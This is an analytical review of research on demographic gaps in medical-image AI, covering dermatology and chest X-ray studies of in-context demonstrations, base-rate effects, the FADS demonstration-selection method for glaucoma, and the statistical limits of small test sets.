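The expectation comes from Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022), in *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set*. They built the Diverse Dermatology Images dataset from 656 photographs of lesions that Stanford clinics had biopsied between 2010 and 2020, so each label comes from a laboratory examination rather than someone's opinion of the photograph. They also recorded each patient's Fitzpatrick skin type, a scale from I (lightest) to VI (darkest).

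They then matched patients with types V and VI to patients with types I and II by diagnosis, sex, age and date of the photograph, and loosened the criteria where no exact match existed. This gave them 207 images of dark skin (48 malignant) and 208 of light skin (49 malignant). The other 241 images show intermediate tones and have no matches.

Three existing classifiers did poorly on these photographs, and worse on dark skin than on light. The table shows the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a classifier rates a random malignant lesion as more suspicious than a random benign one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

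| Classifier | Light skin, before | Dark skin, before | Light skin, after fine-tuning | Dark skin, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.64 | 0.55 | (no access to weights) | (no access to weights) |
| DeepDerm | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| HAM10000 model | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

Fine-tuning is further training that changes a model's weights. Daneshjou and colleagues fine-tuned both classifiers on 60% of the dataset, about 390 images, and averaged the results over 20 random splits. The classifiers improved on both groups, and the gap closed. *DDI-CoCo* (2024) reproduced the gap and its narrowing, and found a similar gap between lesions that stand out from the surrounding skin and lesions that don't.

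If training on 390 diverse images can close the gap, including 150 in a prompt might at least narrow it. One reason for doubt is that AUC measures only how well a classifier ranks lesions within a group. A model could rank lesions equally well in both groups and still call far more of them malignant in one group, and a vision-language model that answers "benign" or "malignant" has to set the cutoff itself.

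The second reason is that the groups also differ in how common their cancers are. Common types such as melanoma and basal cell carcinoma make up 42 of the 49 cancers on light skin but only 16 of the 48 on dark skin. Part of the apparent skin-tone gap may therefore be a gap between common and rare cancers. When Daneshjou and colleagues kept only common diseases, ModelDerm's gap disappeared (0.68 on light skin, 0.70 on dark), although the other two classifiers still did worse on dark skin.

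### The data, models and prompts in BiasICL

Xu and colleagues used the light-skin and dark-skin images and left out the intermediate tones. They set aside 104 images for testing, 52 per group, with about 13 malignant images in each group. They kept the other 311 as a pool of demonstrations.

The second task used CheXpert, a collection of 224,316 chest X-rays with labels that software had extracted from radiologists' reports. The model had to classify X-rays by whether they showed a pneumothorax, a lung that has collapsed because air has leaked into the space around it. The groups were women and men. The pool held 400 patients and the test set 100, and half the X-rays in each group were positive.

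The researchers tested three commercial models from 2024: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The demonstrations did not state a patient's skin tone or sex, so a model could infer them only from the picture. Like Jiang and colleagues, the researchers batched the queries, so a patient's result may depend on which other patients were in the batch.

Claude often declined to answer questions about the X-rays. Xu and colleagues left it out of the first experiment on X-rays and the entire third experiment, so the findings on adding demonstrations cover only two models.

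### Changing the overall share of positive labels

In the first experiment, the number of demonstrations stayed constant while the share with a positive label rose. The models gave more positive answers as the share increased, mostly in a nearly straight line. The two exceptions were X-ray results in which every demonstration was positive. This pattern is called majority label bias, and researchers had already seen it in text models. Xu and colleagues tested for it because some recent work suggested that newer models were less prone to it.

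The test images were the same throughout, so a model that could reliably recognise cancer should have kept giving the same answers. The shift therefore partly reflects these models' uncertainty.

It also casts doubt on the most common form of curation, which uses equal numbers of each label. Half the demonstrations in such a set show malignant lesions, so a model that follows the prompt's base rate will raise too many false alarms in a clinic where at most a quarter of lesions are malignant.

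### Changing the share within each group

In the second experiment, Xu and colleagues again held the number of demonstrations constant, but made positive labels more common in one group than the other. Most models' predictions reflected this difference. The prediction gap reached about 30 percentage points on skin images in each of the three models, but only about 10 on X-rays.

Xu and colleagues' explanation is that a model can follow a group's base rate only if it can tell which group a patient belongs to. To check this, they asked the models to identify the group. All three classified skin type very accurately without any demonstrations. They were much worse at identifying a patient's sex from a chest X-ray, even when given up to 50 demonstrations and judged by their best scores. All three refused to guess a patient's race from an X-ray, however the researchers worded the request. The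 researchers predict that group majority label bias will grow as models get better at recognising groups.

The explanation is plausible, but two tasks are not enough to establish it, since skin photographs and X-rays differ in many other ways. One result also goes against it. A conference reviewer noticed that GPT-4o recognised sex better than the other models did, yet its pneumothorax predictions varied less. Xu and colleagues suggested in their reply that safety training might make a model less likely to use sex in a diagnosis, even when the model can recognise it. If so, a model that recognises groups better is not necessarily more biased.

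### When a model should follow a group's base rate

Suppose a prompt contains 40 demonstrations from each of two groups. In group A, 4 of the 40 are malignant (10%), and in group B, 16 are (40%). Overall, 20 of the 80 are malignant (25%), about the same proportion as in the skin test set.

Now a suspicious lesion arrives, one whose appearance is three times as common among malignant lesions as among benign ones. Let $r$ be the base rate that the model has picked up for the patient's group and $L$ this ratio of three. Bayes' rule then gives the probability $p$ that the lesion is malignant:

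$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{r}{1-r} \times L$$

For a patient in group A, the odds are 1/9 × 3 = 1/3, so $p$ is 25%. For a patient in group B, they are 2/3 × 3 = 2, so $p$ is 67%. A model that answers "malignant" above 50% would call the same lesion benign in group A and malignant in group B. The ratio would have to exceed 9 for the model to answer "malignant" in group A, but only 1.5 in group B.

The effect on a whole test group can be large. Assume that malignant lesions look, on average, 1.5 standard deviations more suspicious than benign ones, with a normal distribution in each class. In a group with 13 cancers and 39 benign lesions, a model that uses the prompt's base rates in this way would get the following results on average.

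| Base rate in the demonstrations | Ratio needed to answer "malignant" | Cancers caught, of 13 | False alarms, of 39 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 3.1 | 0.5 |
| 25% | 3 | 6.6 | 2.7 |
| 40% | 1.5 | 8.9 | 6.0 |

The prediction gap between the 10% and 40% groups is about 22 points, although both groups are equally ill. Base rates matter less when the images are more informative. If malignant lesions look 3 standard deviations more suspicious than benign ones, the difference in the share of cancers caught falls from 45 points to about 14. Base rates should therefore affect more accurate models less, provided the models use them in roughly this way.

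Whether the model is wrong to follow the rates in its examples depends on where those rates come from. If group B's patients at this clinic do have cancer four times as often, using that information reduces total errors, and a doctor might reasonably do the same. If the 40% only reflects how someone put the set together, the model is treating skin tone as evidence of cancer when it isn't. The equal rates in the Diverse Dermatology Images dataset are artificial, because Daneshjou and colleagues included only biopsied lesions and deliberately matched the groups.

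Chance can create the same problem. If the true rate is 25% in both groups and a developer draws 40 random demonstrations from each, the rates in the prompt will differ by ten percentage points or more about a third of the time. With 400 from each group, this happens only about once in a thousand draws. Large sets have a clear advantage when demonstrations are drawn at random, but a developer can get the same balance in a small set by fixing the counts by hand.

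Models also have associations from their training. In *Hearsay*, Vohra (2026) asked three recent models to diagnose an image that was never attached, and varied only the patient's description. Claude Opus 4.7 always declined when the prompt mentioned a "skin mole" but didn't describe the patient. When the prompt described a 65-year-old white man, it diagnosed melanoma in 94 of 100 attempts. GPT-5.4 diagnosed sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, in 77 of 100 attempts for a 32-year-old Black man, and equally often for a Black woman of the same age. Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly always declined.

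Melanoma is more common in older white men, and sarcoidosis in Black Americans, so Vohra cannot tell whether the models have learned accurate rates or a bias. Diagnosing a missing image is an error in either case. The result also depends heavily on wording, since Claude declined all 100 times when Vohra replaced "mole" with "lesion". The result suggests that equal base rates among the demonstrations do not guarantee a neutral starting point.

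Xu and colleagues advise developers to match the base rates in the prompt to those of the patients the model will be used on, both overall and within each group. This avoids accidental shortcuts, but even when the rates are accurate, the model predicts cancer only on stronger evidence in the group where the disease is rarer. It therefore misses a larger share of that group's cancers, which violates equalized odds. Daneshjou and colleagues point out that patients with darker skin already tend to receive skin-cancer diagnoses later, and a model that predicted cancer less readily in them could make those delays worse.

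Matching real-world rates is also impractical in small sets. If 2% of lesions are malignant, 40 random demonstrations have a 45% chance of containing no cancer. For a tool meant to find cancer, using the same cancer rate in every group's demonstrations looks like the safer default. A developer should depart from it only with good local data and after checking how many cancers the model misses in each group. *Fairness in Multi-modal Medical Diagnosis with Demonstration Selection* uses equal rates in its selection method.

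### Adding demonstrations at equal base rates

The third experiment comes closest to addressing the question from 2024. Xu and colleagues matched the base rate in both groups to the test set's, then added demonstrations, up to about 150 skin photographs or 80 X-rays.

| Model and task | Prediction gap without demonstrations | Prediction gap with balanced demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, skin | Close to zero | About 10 points, with more "malignant" answers for dark skin |
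| Gemini 1.5 Pro, skin | About 20 points, with more "malignant" answers for dark skin | Somewhat smaller |
| Both models, X-rays | Roughly even between women and men | Roughly even |

Unequal base rates in the prompt cannot explain GPT-4o's gap, because there were none. Gemini's result is more encouraging, but most of its gap remained.

Xu and colleagues also tracked GPT-4o's F1 score on skin images in each group, using three kinds of demonstration set. One contained only images of dark skin (up to about 80), one only images of light skin (up to about 120), and one equal numbers of both (up to about 160 in total). With all three, the score rose for patients with dark skin and fell for patients with light skin.

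Surprisingly, photographs of light skin improved results only for dark skin. If GPT-4o relied mainly on relevant examples, as the text models in Bertsch and colleagues' experiments seemed to do, demonstrations of light skin should have helped most with light skin. The demonstrations may instead have changed how readily the model predicts cancer in each group, regardless of the skin tone they showed. If so, a developer could not correct the gap simply by adding examples from the group with worse results.

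### Whether the change in F1 is good or bad

According to a later paper by some of the same researchers, GPT-4o performed about equally well on both groups without demonstrations. If fairness means equal performance, the demonstrations made the model less fair, though someone who gives priority to the patients whom older classifiers served worst might welcome the change. Performance improved for one group and fell for the other, so the change isn't levelling down.

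The F1 score also doesn't show what happened to the patients. In a hypothetical group with 13 cancers and 39 benign lesions, the score can rise from 0.40 to 0.50 in two very different ways.

| | Cancers caught | False alarms | Lesions called malignant | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5 | 7 | 12 | 0.40 |
| Model suspects cancer more often | 8 | 11 | 19 | 0.50 |
| Model suspects cancer less often | 5 | 2 | 7 | 0.50 |

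With the first change, the model finds three more cancers but raises four more false alarms. With the second, it finds no more cancers, but five people avoid an unnecessary biopsy. GPT-4o's growing tendency to answer "malignant" more often for dark skin makes something like the first change more likely, but the published results are not enough to confirm it. Ten points on the prediction gap corresponds to about five patients. If all five had benign lesions, calling their lesions malignant would raise the false alarm rate by 13 points. If all five had cancer, it would raise the share of cancers caught by 38 points.

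A model can raise its F1 score without getting better at recognising cancer, by calling more lesions malignant. Calling every lesion malignant would score 0.40 on this test set, and the scores on Xu and colleagues' charts range from roughly 0.2 to 0.6. A model that guessed at random could raise its score from about 0.22 to 0.27 by calling 30% of lesions malignant instead of 20%. Some of the gain for dark skin and some of the loss for light skin could therefore come from a change in how often the model calls a lesion malignant. Separate figures for missed cancers and false alarms would have shown how much.

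### How much 104 images can show

With 52 images per group, the results are very uncertain. If the model calls about 30% of lesions malignant, the standard error of the prediction gap is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.3 \times 0.7}{52}} \approx 0.09$$

or 9 percentage points. Taken alone, a gap of 10 points would be compatible with no gap at all. Gemini's initial gap of about 20 points is more than twice the standard error, so it is less likely to be an accident of which images were in the test set.

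The evidence for a change in GPT-4o is somewhat stronger than this calculation implies, because Xu and colleagues used the same images with and without demonstrations. The effect of an unusually difficult image therefore largely cancels out. How much this helps depends on how many answers changed, which they do not report. If five answers changed, all for dark skin and all from benign to malignant, the gap would grow by about 10 points with a standard error of 4, which is fairly persuasive. If instead six answers for dark skin changed to malignant and one to benign, while two for light skin changed in each direction, the gap would grow by the same amount with a standard error of 6, which could easily be due to chance.

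The X-ray results are no more precise. With 50 images per group, the standard error is about 10 points, so there could be a sizeable gap between groups described as "roughly even". The chart's vertical axis runs from −25 to +15 points, which suggests that at least some measurements or their error bars were far from zero.

F1 scores are even less stable because they depend heavily on the 13 cancers in each group. In the hypothetical example, catching one more cancer at the start would raise the score from 0.40 to 0.46. Xu and colleagues show F1 only for GPT-4o on skin images, the result they call their most interesting. Results that researchers single out as striking tend to look weaker when someone repeats the study.

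A standard calculation shows how large a test set would have to be. Suppose the model catches 75% of cancers in one group and 85% in the other, and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The number of cancers they need in each group is

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2 \times (0.75 \times 0.25 + 0.85 \times 0.15)}{(0.85-0.75)^2} \approx 247$$

If a quarter of lesions are malignant, that means about 1,000 test images per group, 19 times as many as Xu and colleagues had. The Diverse Dermatology Images dataset has fewer than 50 cancers in either group. With 13 cancers per group, a study could reliably detect only a difference of more than 40 points, such as 50% versus 93%. Daneshjou and colleagues could detect gaps in the older classifiers because they used every image and the gaps were large. ModelDerm detected 41% of cancers on light skin and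 12% on dark skin, and DeepDerm detected 69% and 23%.

Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026) met the same limit in *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, which compared four image models on this dataset with 55 to 77 test images per skin-tone group. The accuracy gap between the best and worst groups was 10 to 18 points, but the lightest group did worst with one model and the darkest with another. The researchers describe their skin-tone analysis as underpowered.

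They also found that unfamiliar diseases were a bigger problem than skin tone. A model trained on skin cancer averaged 62% accuracy across the categories on familiar conditions, but 21% on a dataset of mostly non-cancerous ones. Xu and colleagues did not separate common from rare cancers, so disease type may explain part of their results too. Fitzpatrick type is an imperfect measure of skin tone because it describes how skin reacts to ultraviolet light, not what colour it is. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models*, a systematic review, notes that researchers have questioned the measure's validity and repeatability in fairness tests.

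### The reviewers' objections

Xu and colleagues published the study at MICCAI, a medical imaging conference with public reviews. The first reviewer objected to the small number of cancers, the three repetitions per experiment and the lack of statistical tests, and asked whether a different prompt would change the results. The second wanted an explanation for the findings and a comparison with another way of learning from few images, such as training a small classifier on top of a medical model. Both supported publication after reading Xu and colleagues' reply. The third switched from acceptance to rejection because they had not addressed the study's narrow scope or explained why X-rays were a suitable test when the models could barely recognise a patient's sex.

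In that reply, Xu and colleagues argued that test sets of this size are common in medical imaging, and that the official CheXpert test set has only nine positive examples of pneumothorax. Both points are true, but small differences are still hard to detect with so few images. They argued more convincingly that most of their experiments measure how often a model gives a positive answer, which depends less on the particular test images than accuracy does. This argument is convincing for the first two experiments, where the same images receive more positive answers as the share of positive labels rises, but less so for the third, which compares different patients and involves a smaller effect.

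They also reported that different wordings showed the same general trends in informal tests, and that most, but not all, of their findings on label shares were statistically significant with three repetitions. The significance tests cover variation from the choice and order of demonstrations, but not from the choice of test patients, because all three repetitions used the same ones.

There is therefore good evidence that models follow the base rates in a prompt, and that they can do so separately for groups they can recognise. The evidence that balanced demonstrations create new gaps is much weaker. Still, the third experiment provides no evidence that balancing a set of 150 images reliably removes a gap.

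### Tests on other models

In *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for open models that behaved like GPT-4o so that they could examine the models' internal workings. They found the same pattern in OpenFlamingo-3B-Instruct, whose performance improved on dark skin and worsened on light skin as they added demonstrations. The effect therefore isn't unique to GPT-4o, but this result is weak evidence of how common it is, because they were searching for a model that had it and used the same dermatology dataset.

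To find out which image features influenced the model, they used a second model to score each photograph for thousands of concepts, such as "tattoo" or "hair". They then found the pattern in the first model's internal activity that matched each concept and calculated how strongly it affected the probability of the answer "malignant". Two of the influential concepts, "tattoo" and "purpura", corresponded to the blue or purple ink that dermatologists often use to mark a lesion before a biopsy.

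The researchers tested this by adding purple dots to computer-generated pictures of healthy skin. Without demonstrations, the dots made the model more likely to answer "malignant" for both skin tones. With 16 demonstrations, they did so only for dark skin. Demonstrations can therefore change which visual cues a model uses, and the change can differ by group. Janizek and colleagues suggest that ink may be distributed differently among the light-skin and dark-skin demonstrations. If so, a developer would have to check the photographs for ink as well as balance labels and skin tones.

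However, the ink does not yet explain why performance changed. Doctors biopsied every lesion in this dataset, benign or malignant, so an ink mark should be of little use in telling which ones are cancer. Ignoring the ink should therefore have improved performance on light skin, but performance there fell. Either ink is more common on the malignant lesions, or something else is causing the gap.

Outside medicine, the gender of the people shown in demonstrations can change which gender a model makes more errors on. *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning* (Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia, 2026) tested six open models with up to eight demonstrations showing only men, only women, equal numbers of both or a random selection. In one task, the model was shown a person at work and had to continue a sentence with "his" or "her". Without demonstrations, MiniCPM-o 2.6 had an error rate 27.5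 percentage points higher for women than for men. After eight demonstrations showing only women, its error rate was 27.2 points higher for men. In general, demonstrations of one gender mainly increased errors on the other.

This seems to contradict BiasICL, where results for dark skin improved whichever group the demonstrations showed. The findings probably differ because the group is also the answer in the pronoun task. A set showing only women contains only the answer "her", so majority label bias alone would produce the pronoun result. BiasICL kept the share of malignant lesions constant whichever skin tone the demonstrations showed. Xiang and colleagues' results support this explanation, since the effect disappeared when the models answered general questions about images, where the answer need not mention gender.

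Labels may not be the whole explanation, though. When Xiang and colleagues replaced the photographs in image-captioning demonstrations with computer-generated pictures and left the captions unchanged, gender bias fell in most models, so the original photographs must have contributed to the bias.

Neither follow-up tested a current commercial model with hundreds of demonstrations, so it is unknown whether today's leading models would repeat GPT-4o's behaviour. A convincing test would need about 250 cancers per group and separate counts of missed cancers and false alarms.

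## Choosing balanced demonstrations for each query

The demonstrations in BiasICL did not depend on the patient. A developer can instead choose examples for each query that resemble the new image, drawing equally from every group. In *Fairness in Multi-modal Medical Diagnosis with Demonstration Selection*, Li, Gu and colleagues propose a way to do this and test it on detecting glaucoma, a disease that can permanently damage vision, from images of the retina. They report that it consistently reduces gaps between demographic groups, but their tables support a much weaker conclusion.

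Work on tabular data gave the idea some support. *Strategic Demonstration Selection for Improved Fairness in LLM In-Context Learning* reports that deliberately including minority-group examples in prompts made language models fairer without lowering accuracy.

### Three common selection rules

Li and colleagues first compared three existing rules for picking demonstrations from a pool of labelled cases. One of these, random selection, gives every case the same chance of being picked.

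Similarity selection uses an encoder, a model that turns each case into a list of numbers called an embedding. If $e_x$ is the embedding of the query $x$ and $e_i$ that of case $x_i$, their similarity is

$$f(x, x_i) = \frac{e_x \cdot e_i}{\|e_x\|\,\|e_i\|}$$

This score equals 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The rule takes the cases with the highest scores. Lee, Lin and Diao (2026), in *Learning to Select Visual In-Context Demonstrations*, describe it as the dominant way to choose image demonstrations, but say it tends to pick redundant ones. They trained a separate model to choose more varied sets. These sets worked better than similarity selection for estimating factual quantities from images, but not for predicting subjective preferences. They rewarded the model for overall performance, so nothing in its training encouraged equal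 results across groups.

Clustering selection groups similar cases in the pool into clusters, then samples from several clusters for variety. In the glaucoma experiments, Li and colleagues made 64 clusters and took representatives from eight chosen at random.

None of these rules uses a patient's demographic group, so the makeup of the pool largely determines who appears in the prompt. The glaucoma data come from *FairCLIP* (Luo, Shi and colleagues, 2024) and contain images and clinical notes from 10,000 patients at a Boston eye hospital. Of these patients, 76.9% are White, 14.9% are Black and 8.2% are Asian. By ethnicity, 90.6% are non-Hispanic, 4.0% are Hispanic and 5.4% are unspecified. Women make up 56.3% of the patients.

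Li and colleagues measure imbalance as the largest group's share of the demonstrations minus the smallest group's share. The first row below gives the same measure for the whole dataset, calculated from Luo and colleagues' figures.

| Source of the cases | Gender imbalance | Race imbalance | Ethnicity imbalance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole dataset | 12.6% | 68.7% | 86.6% |
| Random selection | 11.2% | 67.3% | 86.3% |
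| Similarity selection | 12.1% | 65.9% | 82.3% |
| Clustering selection | 0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |

Random selection reproduces the dataset's subgroup proportions almost exactly, and similarity selection comes close. The proportions for clustering selection are all multiples of one eighth, which suggests that it used the same eight demonstrations for every query. If so, its perfect gender balance was due to chance, and its results may have been too.

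### Fairness-Aware Demonstration Selection

Li and colleagues call their method Fairness-Aware Demonstration Selection (FADS). Its basic version handles one attribute with two groups, such as gender, and a label with two values. This gives four combinations, for example women with glaucoma and men without it.

The first step is to cluster the pool by similarity and keep only the clusters in which the four combinations are nearly equal in size. Let $q_{sy}(C)$ be the share of patients in cluster $C$ with group $s$ and label $y$, both coded as 0 or 1. In a perfectly even cluster, each of the four shares is a quarter. A cluster's deviation is its total distance from that:

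$$\text{deviation}(C) = \sum_{s=0}^{1} \sum_{y=0}^{1} \left| q_{sy}(C) - \tfrac{1}{4} \right|$$

FADS keeps a fixed number of clusters, choosing those with the smallest deviations. A cluster's deviation is 0 if it is perfectly even and 1.5 if all its patients are in the same group and have the same label. Suppose a small pool has three clusters and the developer wants to keep two.

| Cluster | Women, glaucoma | Women, healthy | Men, glaucoma | Men, healthy | Deviation |
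|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, 20 patients | 5 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 2/20 = 0.10 |
| B, 40 patients | 20 | 4 | 12 | 4 | 24/40 = 0.60 |
| C, 12 patients | 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2/12 = 0.17 |

FADS keeps A and C, which together contain eight patients of each kind.

In the second step, FADS picks the cases most similar to the query within each combination. For a prompt with $D$ demonstrations, it takes $D/4$ from each, so the full set $P(x)$ for query $x$ is

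$$P(x) = T_{00}(x) \cup T_{01}(x) \cup T_{10}(x) \cup T_{11}(x), \qquad |T_{sy}(x)| = \frac{D}{4}$$

Here $T_{sy}(x)$ contains the patients most similar to the query among those with group $s$ and label $y$ in the clusters that FADS kept. With eight demonstrations, each combination of group and label supplies two. Suppose the query is a man's retina and the closest candidates have the following similarities.

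| Combination | Three highest similarities | Chosen by FADS | Chosen by similarity alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, glaucoma | 0.84, 0.79, 0.75 | 2 | 2 |
| Women, healthy | 0.70, 0.66, 0.61 | 2 | 0 |
| Men, glaucoma | 0.93, 0.91, 0.88 | 2 | 3 |
| Men, healthy | 0.86, 0.82, 0.80 | 2 | 3 |

Choosing examples by similarity alone would produce a prompt in which every woman has glaucoma and only half the men do. FADS avoids this, but the examples it selects are slightly less relevant (their average similarity is 0.81 instead of 0.85). The method requires the demographic group of every patient in the pool but not of the new patient, so a clinic would not have to ask new patients for this information.

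The second step alone guarantees equal numbers if each combination has enough patients, so the first step needs another justification, perhaps that it ensures the men and women in the prompt have similar-looking eyes. The first step also discards more than half the pool in the example, and a patient who resembles those in cluster B would get worse matches.

The first step is harder to apply to race. If 7,000 patients form 64 clusters, an average cluster has about 84 White, 16 Black and 9 Asian patients. Clusters with equal numbers of each group will be rare, and many that come close will be small and balanced only by chance.

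### Results on glaucoma

The main test used the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B and eight demonstrations per query. The gaps below are accuracy gaps in percentage points.

| Measure | None (zero-shot) | Random | Similarity | Clustering | FADS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 64.9% | 65.0% | 65.3% | 64.7% | 66.4% |
| Gender gap | 5.14 | 4.14 | 3.21 | 1.81 | 3.73 |
| Race gap | 11.33 | 5.56 | 4.15 | 3.63 | 7.09 |
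| Ethnicity gap | 13.18 | 8.53 | 15.03 | 12.70 | 6.42 |
| Average gap | 9.88 | 6.08 | 7.46 | 6.05 | 5.75 |

FADS has the highest accuracy and the lowest average gap, but its average gap is only 0.30 points below that of clustering. Its advantage in average gap comes entirely from ethnicity. Its race gap is larger than those of all three simpler rules, and its gender gap is larger than those of two of them.

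Li and colleagues argue that FADS works by balancing the demonstrations, but they report how balanced its demonstrations are only for an extended version that balances gender and race together. That version eliminated imbalance on both, but its ethnicity imbalance was 88.2%, higher than under any other selection rule. If the main results come from this version, the gap shrank most on ethnicity, which it did not balance. The results may instead come from the basic version, which balances one attribute, but Li and colleagues do not specify which one in the main table.

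Every rule, including random selection, reduced the gender and race gaps compared with zero-shot, which suggests that having demonstrations mattered more than balancing them. But the demonstrations barely changed overall accuracy, and the study did not report each group's accuracy, so the gaps may have narrowed partly because accuracy fell for the groups that had been doing better. That would be a serious concern here. Luo and colleagues cite research in which Black people were 4.4 times as likely as White people to have undiagnosed and untreated glaucoma. An accuracy gap alone doesn't show whether a model misses more cases among Black people.

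The study also provides little evidence about large sets. Its prompts had 4 to 16 demonstrations, and the published comparisons of FADS cover only 4 and 8. Li and colleagues describe tests on chest X-rays, with 2,500 images for each of three conditions, but no table is labelled as showing those results.

### Gaps that chance would produce

The gap between the best and worst groups' scores can never be negative, so random errors in those scores don't average out to zero. *Fairness-Aware Multimodal Transformer Modeling for Real-Time Student Attention Estimation* (2026), which uses the same kind of measure, points out that adding more groups makes an extreme result more likely, and that a few people can dominate the score of a small group.

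For three groups, the gap equals half the sum of the absolute differences between the pairs. If the model is equally accurate in every group, with accuracy $p$, and group $g$ has $n_g$ test patients, the expected gap is therefore roughly

$$\text{expected gap} \approx \frac{0.8}{2} \sum_{g<h} \sqrt{p(1-p)\left(\frac{1}{n_g}+\frac{1}{n_h}\right)}$$

The 0.8 is the average size of a normally distributed error, measured in standard deviations. With two groups there is only one pair, so there is no need to halve the result.

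Zubair, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *MultiFair*, count 1,537 White, 305 Black and 158 Asian patients in the official test set of 2,000. The dataset's overall shares imply about 80 Hispanic patients and 108 of unspecified ethnicity in that set. Li and colleagues treat patients of unspecified ethnicity as a third group. They state that they tested on 1,000 patients, not 2,000, so the table shows both sizes, with 65% accuracy in every group.

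| Attribute | Expected gap, 2,000 patients | Expected gap, 1,000 patients | Measured with FADS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 1.7 | 2.4 | 3.73 |
| Race | 4.7 | 6.6 | 7.09 |
| Ethnicity | 6.9 | 9.7 | 6.42 |

A perfectly fair model would thus have an average ethnicity gap at least as large as the one measured with FADS. The comparison between selection rules is just as uncertain. FADS beat random selection on ethnicity by 2.1 points, but with only 80 Hispanic patients, each one changes the group's accuracy by 1.25 points, so two different answers could account for the whole advantage. Testing every rule on the same patients makes the comparison somewhat more precise, but the published results have no error bars, so readers can't judge how much.

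The same problem undermines the main evidence that imbalance causes unfairness. Li and colleagues plot imbalance in the demonstrations against the accuracy gap, with one point for each combination of three rules and three attributes, and report a correlation of 0.67. Ethnicity has very small groups, which produce both a high imbalance and a large gap by chance, while gender has two large groups, which produce neither. The correlation would therefore be positive even if the demonstrations had no effect.

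The nine pairs of figures in the published tables have an overall correlation of 0.65, close to the reported one. Comparing the rules within each attribute is a fairer check, and only gender shows the expected pattern. On race, clustering had the highest imbalance (75%) and the smallest gap. On ethnicity, random selection had the highest imbalance (86%) and the smallest gap. The correlation is about −0.14 when each attribute's average is subtracted from its three points. This comparison provides no evidence of a real effect, though nine points are too few to rule one out.

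### Contradictions between the tables

A second experiment doubled the pool from 2,500 to 5,000 cases. The race gap fell by 14.9 points with FADS, slightly more than with any other method, and Li and colleagues conclude that FADS benefits from a larger pool.

| Measure | None (zero-shot) | Random | Similarity | FADS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race gap, 2,500 cases | 34.90 | 32.49 | 38.02 | 36.46 |
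| Race gap, 5,000 cases | 23.29 | 21.54 | 23.29 | 21.54 |
| Change | −11.61 | −10.95 | −14.73 | −14.92 |

A zero-shot prompt doesn't use the pool, so its gap should not have changed. Something else must have differed between the two runs, perhaps the test patients, and that difference probably explains most of the fall in the other columns too. Relative to zero-shot, the gap improved by 3.3 points with FADS and by 3.1 with similarity selection. With 5,000 cases, FADS and random selection had the same gap.

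The zero-shot gap in this table is also two to three times the 11.33 points in the main results. The table doesn't name a dataset or model, so it may report results from a different test. If it does, the benefit of adding demonstrations did not carry over to that test, since no method reduced the zero-shot gap by more than 2.4 points at either pool size.

Another problem with the comparison of 4 and 8 demonstrations is that its figures for 8 should match the main results, but two of the rows appear under the wrong method. Each cell below gives accuracy, gender gap and race gap.

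| Selection | Main results | Comparison of 4 and 8 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 65.0%, 4.14, 5.56 | 65.5%, 4.49, 4.79 |
| Similarity | 65.3%, 3.21, 4.15 | 65.0%, 4.14, 5.56 |
| FADS | 66.4%, 3.73, 7.09 | 65.3%, 3.21, 4.15 |

Someone most likely shifted the rows by one. This matters because Li and colleagues use the second set of figures to argue that the race gap under FADS shrinks with more demonstrations, from 7.35 points with four to 4.15 with eight. If the main results are correct, the race gap barely changed, falling only to 7.09 with eight, and the gender gap grew from 2.80 to 3.73.

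The illustration of why FADS is needed doesn't match the dataset's demographics. It presents a set chosen by similarity, 75% male and 50% White, as favouring majority groups. But men are a minority in the dataset, and the set under-represents White patients, who make up 77% of the dataset. The set does leave out Black patients, which is a better argument for controlling its composition.

*Fairness in Multi-modal Medical Diagnosis with Demonstration Selection* first appeared in November 2025, and a later copy has the same tables. Until someone corrects and repeats the experiments, the results are too unreliable to show that FADS is fairer than random selection.

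### Balancing the pool or the prompt

The idea behind FADS could still be sound, even though the evidence for it is poor. Xiang and colleagues test one part of it more cleanly, whether a balanced pool is enough. In their image-captioning task, an error is a caption that gives the wrong gender for the person shown. About two thirds of the people in the pool were men, so similarity selection mostly picked men.

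With eight demonstrations chosen by similarity, Phi-3.5-vision's error rate was about 2.3 points higher for women than for men. The gap was 1.9 points when the demonstrations showed only men, and 0.75 when they showed equal numbers of men and women. Without demonstrations it was 0.09 points, but mainly because the model mentioned gender in only 21% of its captions and so had few chances to get it wrong.

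Xiang and colleagues then removed men from the pool until it was balanced and applied similarity selection again. This reduced the bias, but three of the six models were still more biased than when the prompt had equal numbers of men and women, because the most similar images can be mostly of one gender even when the pool is balanced. This supports the second step of FADS, which sets how many men and women appear in the prompt itself.

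But balancing the number of demonstrations from each group doesn't reliably remove a gap either. In one version of the pronoun task, the photograph shows two people, such as a doctor and a patient, and the model must continue a phrase like "the doctor and" with "his" or "her". The figures below are the error rate for men minus the error rate for women, so a negative number means more errors on women. The figures for eight demonstrations are averages over five draws.

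| Model | No demonstrations | Eight random | Eight balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL | −8.9 | −31.7 | −50.4 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | −45.4 | 19.9 | 3.3 |
| Idefics3 | −8.1 | −21.3 | −15.4 |
| Phi-3.5-vision | 35.9 | 40.2 | 14.8 |
| InternVL3.5 | −3.4 | 3.3 | −2.6 |
| Qwen3-VL | 3.6 | −9.4 | −10.7 |

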